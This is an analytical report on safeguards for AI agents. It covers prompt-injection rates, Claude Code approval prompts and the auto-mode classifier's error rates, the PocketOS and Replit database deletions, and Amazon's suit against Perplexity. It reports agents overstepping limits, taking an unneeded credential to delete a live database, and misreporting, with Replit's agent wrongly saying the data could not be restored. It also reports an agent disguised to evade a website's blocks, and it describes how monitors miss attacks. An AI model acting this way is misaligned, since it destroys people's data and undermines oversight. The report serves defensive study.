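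Google checks the actions its model proposes before they are carried out. The Decoder described the 2025 version as a service that reviewed every proposed action. Google's *Computer use* explains to developers that the response to each request may now include a safety decision, which marks the action as allowed, in need of the user's confirmation, or blocked. The developer's program must then act on that decision. According to *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation, Google added a warning in June 2026 that turning off safety policies does not guarantee that the confirmation requests will stop, and that applications must still handle them.

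The table shows what the maker builds in and what it leaves to the deployer. The middle column describes Operator in 2025, the finished product that OpenAI documented most fully, and the right-hand column draws on the makers' guidance for developers.

| Safeguard | Comes with the finished product | Left to a deployer using an API |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | OpenAI gave the agent its own browser | Set up a container or virtual machine, or rent one |
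| Refusal of harmful tasks | Model training, plus OpenAI's bans on some risky tasks | Training carries over; add bans that suit the business |
| Limits on websites | OpenAI blocked some sites | Write the list of permitted sites |
| Access to accounts and files | User decides what to open to the agent | Decide which logins, files and data the agent can reach |
| Confirmation of significant actions | Model asks, and the product waits for the user | Hold the action, show it to a person and wait for an answer |
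| Supervision on sensitive sites | Watch mode pauses when the user leaves | Build the pause |
| Detection of prompt injection | Monitor pauses the agent | Anthropic scans by default; with OpenAI's warnings, the program must respond |
| Limits on use | OpenAI set rate limits | Set limits on steps, time and cost |

The columns overlap somewhat. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, Astra is off by default for business customers at launch. Their administrators can limit the websites and desktop programs it uses, restrict uploads and downloads, and decide when a person must confirm an action. A company that buys the finished product therefore also makes some of a deployer's choices, but by selecting settings rather than writing the controls.

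Only the deployer knows which actions are significant in its business, which is a good reason to let it change safeguards. Operator, for example, refused bank transactions for everyone, a rule that would not work for a bank that wants an agent for its own payments staff. But this doesn't justify leaving a safeguard off until the deployer adds it. Anthropic's scanning is on until a customer asks to remove it. Google's 2026 announcement, which Taxheal's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* reprints, offers business customers two optional safeguards, one that requires confirmation of sensitive or irreversible actions and one that stops a task when the system detects an indirect injection. The deployers least likely to turn these on are probably the ones that know least about the risk.

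The makers' warnings are also in tension with their marketing. Google promotes computer use to businesses but still calls it a preview and advises developers to avoid using it for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where nobody could correct a serious error. A deployer that ignores this advice can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. But the maker has foreseen the harm too, and its warning alone doesn't make the product safer for the third party whose data the agent handles.

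### Why a 97% score can be too low

If a score of 97.13% against indirect injection is the share of attacks that the model resists, 2.87% of attacks succeed. This rate is per attack, so the danger depends on how many hostile pages an agent encounters.

Suppose an agent opens 200 web pages a day, one page in 1,000 contains an attack, and 2.87% of attacks succeed. The agent meets a hostile page about every five days, and an attack succeeds about twice a year (200 × 0.001 × 0.0287 × 365 ≈ 2.1). An individual might accept that risk for an agent that compares prices. A company running 1,000 such agents would meet 200 hostile pages a day and could expect between five and six successful attacks daily.

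The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and for some agents the attacker can choose the rate, because anyone who knows the address of an inbox that an agent reads can send it any number of messages. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in 24 attempts and about a 95% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because a weak attack may fail every time, while one that works may keep working against every agent that uses the same model until the maker fixes the weakness.

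A monitor lowers the rate but also interrupts harmless work. Suppose the company adds one that performs as Operator's did in 2025, catching 99% of attacks and raising false alarms on 46 screens in 13,704. If the monitor's misses are independent of the model's, successful attacks fall from more than five a day to about 21 a year. But with one screen per page, the monitor also stops the agents on about 670 harmless pages a day. Fewer than one alarm in four would be real, and someone would have to deal with all of them or let the agents continue unchecked.

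*Safety in building agents*, OpenAI's guide for companies using its agent-building tools, recommends requiring approval for every operation by an outside tool, including those that only read data. It also warns that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked even with all its mitigations in place. After such a failure, an agent that reads public pages in an isolated browser with no logins might return a false price. If the deployer has signed the same agent in to a company mailbox, an attacker may be able to read the mail and send messages in the company's name.

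## Approval prompts in Claude Code: how much human review achieves

An approval step prevents harm only if the reviewer notices what is wrong with the request. In 2026 Anthropic published figures on how people respond to approval requests in Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer and any systems that computer can reach.

### The original design

Under its original default, Claude Code could only read files and needed approval or standing permission for anything more. When Anthropic explained this design in 2025, it stressed control over high-stakes decisions. Its example was an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions and should get a person's agreement before cancelling any. The prompts in Claude Code covered far more than such decisions, and a user could get the same kind of question about a command that runs a program's tests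 as about one that wipes a disk.

Users who tired of approval prompts had two alternatives. They could run the agent in a sandbox, which Anthropic considers safe but laborious because each new capability needs configuring. Or they could turn off all prompts with the "dangerously skip permissions" option, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

### What users did with the prompts

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the feature that later replaced most of those prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97% in August.

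These rates don't prove that anyone was careless, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most requests were probably routine, but notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single requests, so the same users evidently do object to some things. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

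The settings users chose are better evidence, because they show people giving up review altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are narrow, but Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

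Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often people who signed up after 19 September 2025 let Claude run without any manual approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the five months before the study averaged about five a day, so the higher figure describes unusually heavy users, who may have been more trusting from the start.

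Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage isn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The figures show that experienced users direct the work, but they are weak evidence that those users would stop a destructive command, which can finish before anyone has read it.

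To look beyond Claude Code, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who build on its API, and had Claude judge each from its context. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share with a person involved was 67% on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest.

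Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. It also couldn't link calls into whole sessions or tell real financial trades from simulated ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that sends payments or letters would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

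### Testing the reviewers

None of these figures measures whether people catch dangerous requests. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

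The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The decline fits what we would expect if people tire of prompts, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session testers missed the dangerous command about five times in six.

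The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. An engineer guarding a company's live database would probably do better than 13.6%, though the study can't show by how much. Anthropic was also measuring its own product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. It reports that business users who adopted the replacement deliver about 25% more code changes.

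In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an independent study, 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Researchers tracked the participants' gaze, physical signs and actions. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. The study tested how people review finished work rather than how they approve commands, but in both cases people accepted things that looked normal.

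### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether the agent may go ahead. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would soon become the default in most of its other Claude apps. The company's published tests cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well auto mode works in other apps or for other kinds of tasks.

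Anthropic describes three levels of checking:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends the broad rules that would let any script run.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

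The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning at length before making the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't sway it towards approval. It checks whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting copies that colleagues share.

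When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person gets involved if the agent asks for permission, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops. Since the August update, the classifier has also had a category of actions that it should never approve, such as sending company secrets to an outside service.

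Anthropic published error rates in both directions for the version it described in its engineering account.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions wrongly allowed, from 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions wrongly allowed, from 1,000 machine-generated attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

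Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those cases came from real work. But the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A deployer can reduce this risk by writing instructions that state exactly what the agent may do.

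The second stage makes the product much less annoying, but it lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions as the fast filter alone. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the fast filter alone would stop about 850, and both stages together stop about 40. Anthropic chose to use both stages. A deployer whose agent could do catastrophic damage might prefer the fast filter alone, but if it sent all 850 harmless actions to an employee for approval, it would recreate the habit of approving actions without checking them.

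### What the error rates mean for a deployer

In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day that need checking, and 10 of them are dangerous. At the published rates, the classifier would let through about two of the dangerous actions and block about 40 harmless ones. People who reviewed like the testers would let through eight or nine of the dangerous ones. The figure of 10 is hypothetical, and the deployer would have to estimate the real number from its own logs. Two failures a day might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a lost draft, but not if it is a lost customer database. To protect the database,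 the deployer needs a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as not giving the agents its password.

Evidence from real use is weaker than the experimental evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade them for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

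Outside firms have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the safeguards off.

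Auto mode does well compared with the average user, which is the standard Anthropic uses. The company concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Who takes the blame when review fails

Low catch rates matter for responsibility because an approval prompt leaves a record that a person agreed to the action. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails in a way they had little power to control. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

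One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in one crucial tank, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe where the accident began. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in safety features were off while that software was driving. But press coverage soon focused on the safety driver, who had been looking down.

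Blame doesn't always fall this way. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, but the public blamed the manufacturer instead of the technicians. By the time the press reported the accidents, months of investigation had already traced the fault to the software. Elish also limits her claim to how the public perceives blame and doesn't discuss legal liability.

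Passi argued in the 2025 position paper *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that people can't yet oversee agents effectively, partly because of gaps between the goal a user states, the plan the agent makes and what the agent does. Passi and Singh extended the argument in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) with fieldwork in a biology laboratory. They say intervention works only when people also know the system's limits, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Developers tend to supply a pause button or an approval prompt because these are easier to build than a clear account of the agent's work.

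Researchers asked an agent to compare the speeds of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent the group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they examined the steps. Someone asked to approve the final figure would have seen nothing wrong. But reading the steps can be impractical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

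Anthropic's experiment only partly supports this argument. The testers were such poor reviewers that a developer can't count on approval prompts to prevent harm. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, the testers had the command on the screen, and Anthropic describes it as clearly dangerous. A tester who read and understood it could have refused, so a user who approves such a command without reading it deserves some blame.

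That doesn't excuse the developer. If most people fail at a task under ordinary conditions, its designer could have learned this by testing. The hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* and the fruit fly analysis are closer to Elish's cases, because the reviewer had to look for evidence that the agent's output didn't show.

Auto mode changes who makes the decision. If the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, no user clicked "approve", and the judgement came from a system that Anthropic built, tuned and turned on by default. But the advice to review high-stakes changes personally relies on users to recognise that a task is high-stakes and change the setting. Users who don't know about the advice could still take the blame for not following it.

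### Asking less often

People often reply to this argument that approval fails because developers ask for it too often, so developers should reserve it for the few irreversible actions. Passi and Singh partly agree, since they want deliberate pauses at points where the user can still change the outcome. Anthropic opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in avoiding such rules, but its later experiment gives its position some support.

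Selective approval seems feasible given the 0.8% figure. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls would need to ask about eight of them, which is few enough for a person to read properly. But asking less often may not be enough, because the fresh testers had seen few prompts and still missed most of the dangerous ones. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that the form of the question also matters. A plan describes in ordinary language what is about to happen, while a permission prompt may show only a line of code. It is a reasonable guess that people would review rare, clearly explained requests more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't published a direct test of this.

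Someone also has to pick the eight actions. In Claude Code, the command-line tool can do almost anything, so a model has to judge each command, and the person never sees the dangerous ones the model allows. A deployer whose agent has a separate tool for each job can do better. If one tool only sends payments, ordinary software can hold every payment until a person approves it. Approval has to come before the action because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, emergency stops and rollbacks may be useless once an agent has done something irreversible.

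A person can also exercise control before the agent starts, by deciding what it can access and which actions it must never take. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this counts as human oversight, even though nobody is watching each step. If that is right, the deployer who set the limits is often more responsible for an accident than the employee at the screen. Passi and Singh would also require deployers to give reviewers the time, training and authority to refuse at any approval steps that remain.

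## The PocketOS deletion: an agent with credentials it did not need

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It used a credential that PocketOS had created for a different job and left in a file.

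### What the agent did

Most of the known details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

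To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to prove it has permission to act. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, identifying the volume only by a code. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

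The volume held the production (live) database. The backups Railway kept with it disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Records of some newer customers survived only in the payment system, which was still billing them.

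Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. News coverage called this a confession, but Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The reply is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The deletion was not a git command, so it violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording.

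### How Railway recovered the data

Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover any data. The data came back on 26 or 27 April (reports differ), and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane and Cooper both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. The 30 minutes seem to run from a direct conversation at the end of the weekend, not from Crane's first message.

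Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware or a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion request had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy the engineers used.

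Railway had given other customers a different answer. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgres volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same API request and lost their live data. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, another customer, davidmreed, described losing a volume through an automated set-up tool and learned that Railway couldn't recover data after user-initiated deletions.

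Abdelwahab doesn't explain why Railway could recover PocketOS's data after telling others that recovery was impossible. Crane's post drew millions of views, but there is no evidence that the attention led to the recovery. Deployers can't rely on a recovery that the provider hasn't promised.

### The model and the coding tool

The first failure came when Opus 4.6 met an obstacle and looked for more access, when it should have reported the problem and stopped. Anthropic could train its models to do this less often, but it couldn't have guaranteed that the model would stop in this case. The auto mode classifier is part of Claude Code, so a company that runs the same model inside Cursor doesn't get it.

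Anysphere, which makes Cursor, controlled the software that ran the agent. According to Crane, Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. He also cites a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, in which an agent kept running commands after a user told it to run nothing. If his account is right, Anysphere had reason to expect that agents would sometimes fail to follow written instructions. It could have run the agent in a sandbox that blocked requests to unapproved addresses, or held each of those requests until someone approved it.

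Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command or whether PocketOS had turned approval off, which matters for dividing the blame between the two companies. An approval prompt might not have saved the database, because people often approve dangerous commands and a reviewer couldn't have told from the volume's code that it held live data. Tom's Hardware found no public statement from Anysphere or Anthropic that week, so only Crane's account of these events is available.

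### The token, and least privilege in practice

In January 2026, Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens, which work in only one environment, such as staging. Crane was therefore wrong to write that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. The reference also warned that a token tied to a personal account could reach all of that account's resources. PocketOS had this kind of token and could have learned how much access it gave.

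But Crane was right that Railway didn't let customers limit a token to one kind of operation. The table compares the choices, using the current descriptions in Railway's *Public API*.

| Token | What it reaches | Could an agent have used it to delete the live database? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can reach | Yes, and one did |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace | Yes, if the database was in that workspace |
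| Project token for staging | The staging environment | No |
| Project token for production | The production environment | Probably, because the token isn't limited by operation |

The last row complicates Abdelwahab's claim that the right kind of token existed. PocketOS wanted to manage web domains, and the domains its customers used presumably belonged to the live system. A production token would have kept the agent out of PocketOS's other projects but would probably still have let it delete the database. Least privilege here required a token limited to changing domains, and only Railway could offer one.

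Customers had asked for something similar. In *API Token Read Only Access*, a forum thread started by mariocodesforfun, another customer asked around January 2026 for read-only tokens because they would make it safer to use Railway with AI agents. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route gave too much access. By August, Railway was telling customers to pick the token with the least access that would do the job.

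PocketOS could have protected the token regardless of what Railway offered. A company can keep credentials in a secrets manager, a program that releases each one only to the software that needs it. The company can also run the agent under an account that can't open other projects' files, and cancel tokens once a job is finished. Railway also offers a connection for AI tools in which the customer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, so no long-lived token is stored on the disk.

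Auditing agents' credentials is the easiest first step. *pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete* describes how a two-person firm checked its five agents after reading about PocketOS and found that three held credentials they didn't need. This is one firm's account of itself, but it suggests that PocketOS wasn't unusually careless.

### Separating test systems from live ones

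Developers separate environments so that a mistake in testing can't reach customers. Proper separation requires giving the test system its own copy of the software, its own database, filled with invented or copied data, and its own credentials, which the live system rejects. Some companies also put the test and live systems in different accounts with the hosting provider.

Railway's environments are meant to be separate, and Abdelwahab writes that an action in one doesn't affect another. But an account token works in all of them, and PocketOS kept one within the agent's reach even though it had a separate staging environment. It isn't clear whether the agent chose the wrong volume or the two environments shared one. Either way, a staging-only token, or no token, would have prevented the request from deleting anything outside staging.

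PocketOS could have checked before the deletion whether its environments were separate. A developer can sign in as the agent does, list every system that responds, and try to change a harmless test record in the live database. If the change succeeds, the environments aren't separate.

### Recoverable deletion and backups

Even though the agent had the wrong token, a delay would have prevented the loss. Many systems use soft deletion, which hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway's dashboard already did this. Abdelwahab explained in a post before the incident that deleting a volume there automatically schedules it for later erasure. The customer has 48 hours to cancel, but the API request skipped this delay.

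Only Railway could close this gap, and it did so within a week. It extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 1 May 2026) and also delayed the deletion of the backups. The speed of the fix makes the earlier design harder to excuse, especially since Railway staff had explained the gap to antjanlaban on the forum.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the company may not notice until Monday, after the 48 hours have passed. The delay also may not cover wiping, which empties a volume without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a volume in May, and the reply treated wiping as an exception to the grace period. According to Railway's *Backups* documentation, wiping a volume also deletes all its backups.

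Customers had noticed that danger before the PocketOS deletion. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny, who often wiped test volumes, worried about accidentally wiping the live one and losing its backups too. PocketOS could also have known, because Crane's evidence that the backups are deleted with the volume came from Railway's own documentation.

The remedy is a backup that the same credential can't delete. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from after the incident, recommends exporting the database on a schedule and storing the export offsite, with a nightly export as its example. With nightly exports, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings instead of three months. Customers following the guide can keep the export in Railway's own storage, but an agent with an account token could presumably delete it there, so storage with another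 company is safer.

The guide also tells customers to practise restoring the database and to record how long it took and how old the copy was. From this, a deployer can estimate how long its customers would be without their records and how much they would lose. On that Saturday, PocketOS's copy was three months old.

### Why Replit's earlier accident didn't prevent this one

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, an AI coding and hosting company, deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. Its later answer that the data couldn't be restored was wrong, and Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function. Futurism noted the similarity to this incident when it covered the PocketOS deletion.

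In both cases, the agent violated written instructions and destroyed data that nobody had asked it to touch, and the owner at first believed the loss was permanent. But Replit's product had connected its agent to the live database, while the PocketOS agent had to find a credential that nobody had given it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Replit could do this for all its customers because it supplied both the agent and the database. At PocketOS, Anysphere supplied the agent, Railway hosted the database, and PocketOS stored the token. Replit's changes didn't apply to any of these companies, and each could assume that another had taken precautions.

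A newer model, Claude Opus 5, has since made the same mistake. In July 2026, the Russian security news report *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) described how it had confused a live database with a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Was the model at fault, or the permissions?

Crane blamed Anysphere and Railway, and put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions. Each had reasons for his account. Crane had contacted lawyers, though any recovery would depend partly on his contracts, and Railway was promoting its own agent tools. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, which sells database tools, Madden (2026) treats such losses as failures of tools.

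The case against the permissions is strong because a person had already made a similar mistake with the same request. Another Railway customer, antjanlaban, picked the wrong volume, and Railway's API did not catch the error. A safer API would have protected both customers, while a better model would have helped only PocketOS.

Narrow permissions also protect a company more reliably than a more careful model does. No company involved has published how often its agents try to delete live data without being asked, so suppose it happens in one session out of 100,000. A company whose 20 developers each start 10 sessions a day would run about 50,000 sessions a year, so it could expect one attempt every two years, or one every four years if the model were twice as careful. If the agent had no credential that worked on the live system, every attempt would fail.

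But this doesn't excuse the model's behaviour. antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, whereas nobody told the agent to delete anything, and it took a credential from an unrelated file to do so. We would blame a contractor who did that, even if someone had left the key out. An agent can't carry blame as a contractor can, so responsibility depends on whether Anthropic and Anysphere did enough to prevent behaviour that they could have foreseen. Neither company has published the evidence that would settle this.

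Whether a deployer can remove a dangerous permission depends on the agent's job. PocketOS's agent didn't need to delete a live volume, so it could have done its work without that permission. One of the two-person firm's five agents, however, cleans up a database, which requires permission to delete records. Narrower credentials can keep that agent out of other systems, but it still needs access to the records it cleans up. The firm therefore has to rely on the model's judgement and on being able to undo its mistakes.

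## Amazon against Perplexity: a user's permission and a website's refusal

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can search Amazon's store and place orders through the user's account. Shoppers chose to let the agent into their accounts, whereas PocketOS never meant its agent to have the token it used. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out, Perplexity refused, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws.

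### How Comet shops, and what Amazon objected to

Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, described Perplexity's Comet in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its agent to find something on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. The companies told the court that Amazon's servers exchange data with the user's browser and never directly with Perplexity's servers.

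Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this after the launch. The main dispute was over the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would reveal the agent and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the agent. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also claims that the two companies agreed to a pause in 2024 and that Perplexity broke the agreement by making the agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser.

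Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the store's public pages, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet's agent worked inside customers' accounts, and Amazon said it could not tell the agent's activity from a person's. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) to stop using Comet's agents to enter Amazon's sites covertly. Amazon sued within days.

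### What the courts have decided

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue anyone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of losses in a year. California has a similar law. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the agent, so the agent's actions are Perplexity's. It wrote in its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), that trespass is still unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without making Apple a visitor to the shop.

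On 9 March 2026, the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial, after indicating that the decision was a close call. She reasoned that a customer's permission does not necessarily amount to Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. She drew on a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept causing messages to go out on Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy all the Amazon data they had obtained. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal.

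On 4 August a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. They interpreted "access" as entering a computer system and concluded that the user enters Amazon's system, using the agent as a tool. Because the Act is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve any real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

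The panel ruled only on who accesses the computers, so it did not decide whether a user's permission is enough, and it neither endorsed nor rejected Chesney's view of authorisation. Smith wrote that the result might differ if evidence showed that Perplexity controlled the agent in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. He also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with customers.

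The ruling may therefore offer less protection to a deployer whose agent uses a browser on the deployer's own servers. Those servers contact the shop directly, which Perplexity said its servers never did for Comet. Legal risk could then depend on where the browser runs, even if the customer's permission and the order are the same.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" in its petition (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). That accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on the companies'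 descriptions of how Comet works.

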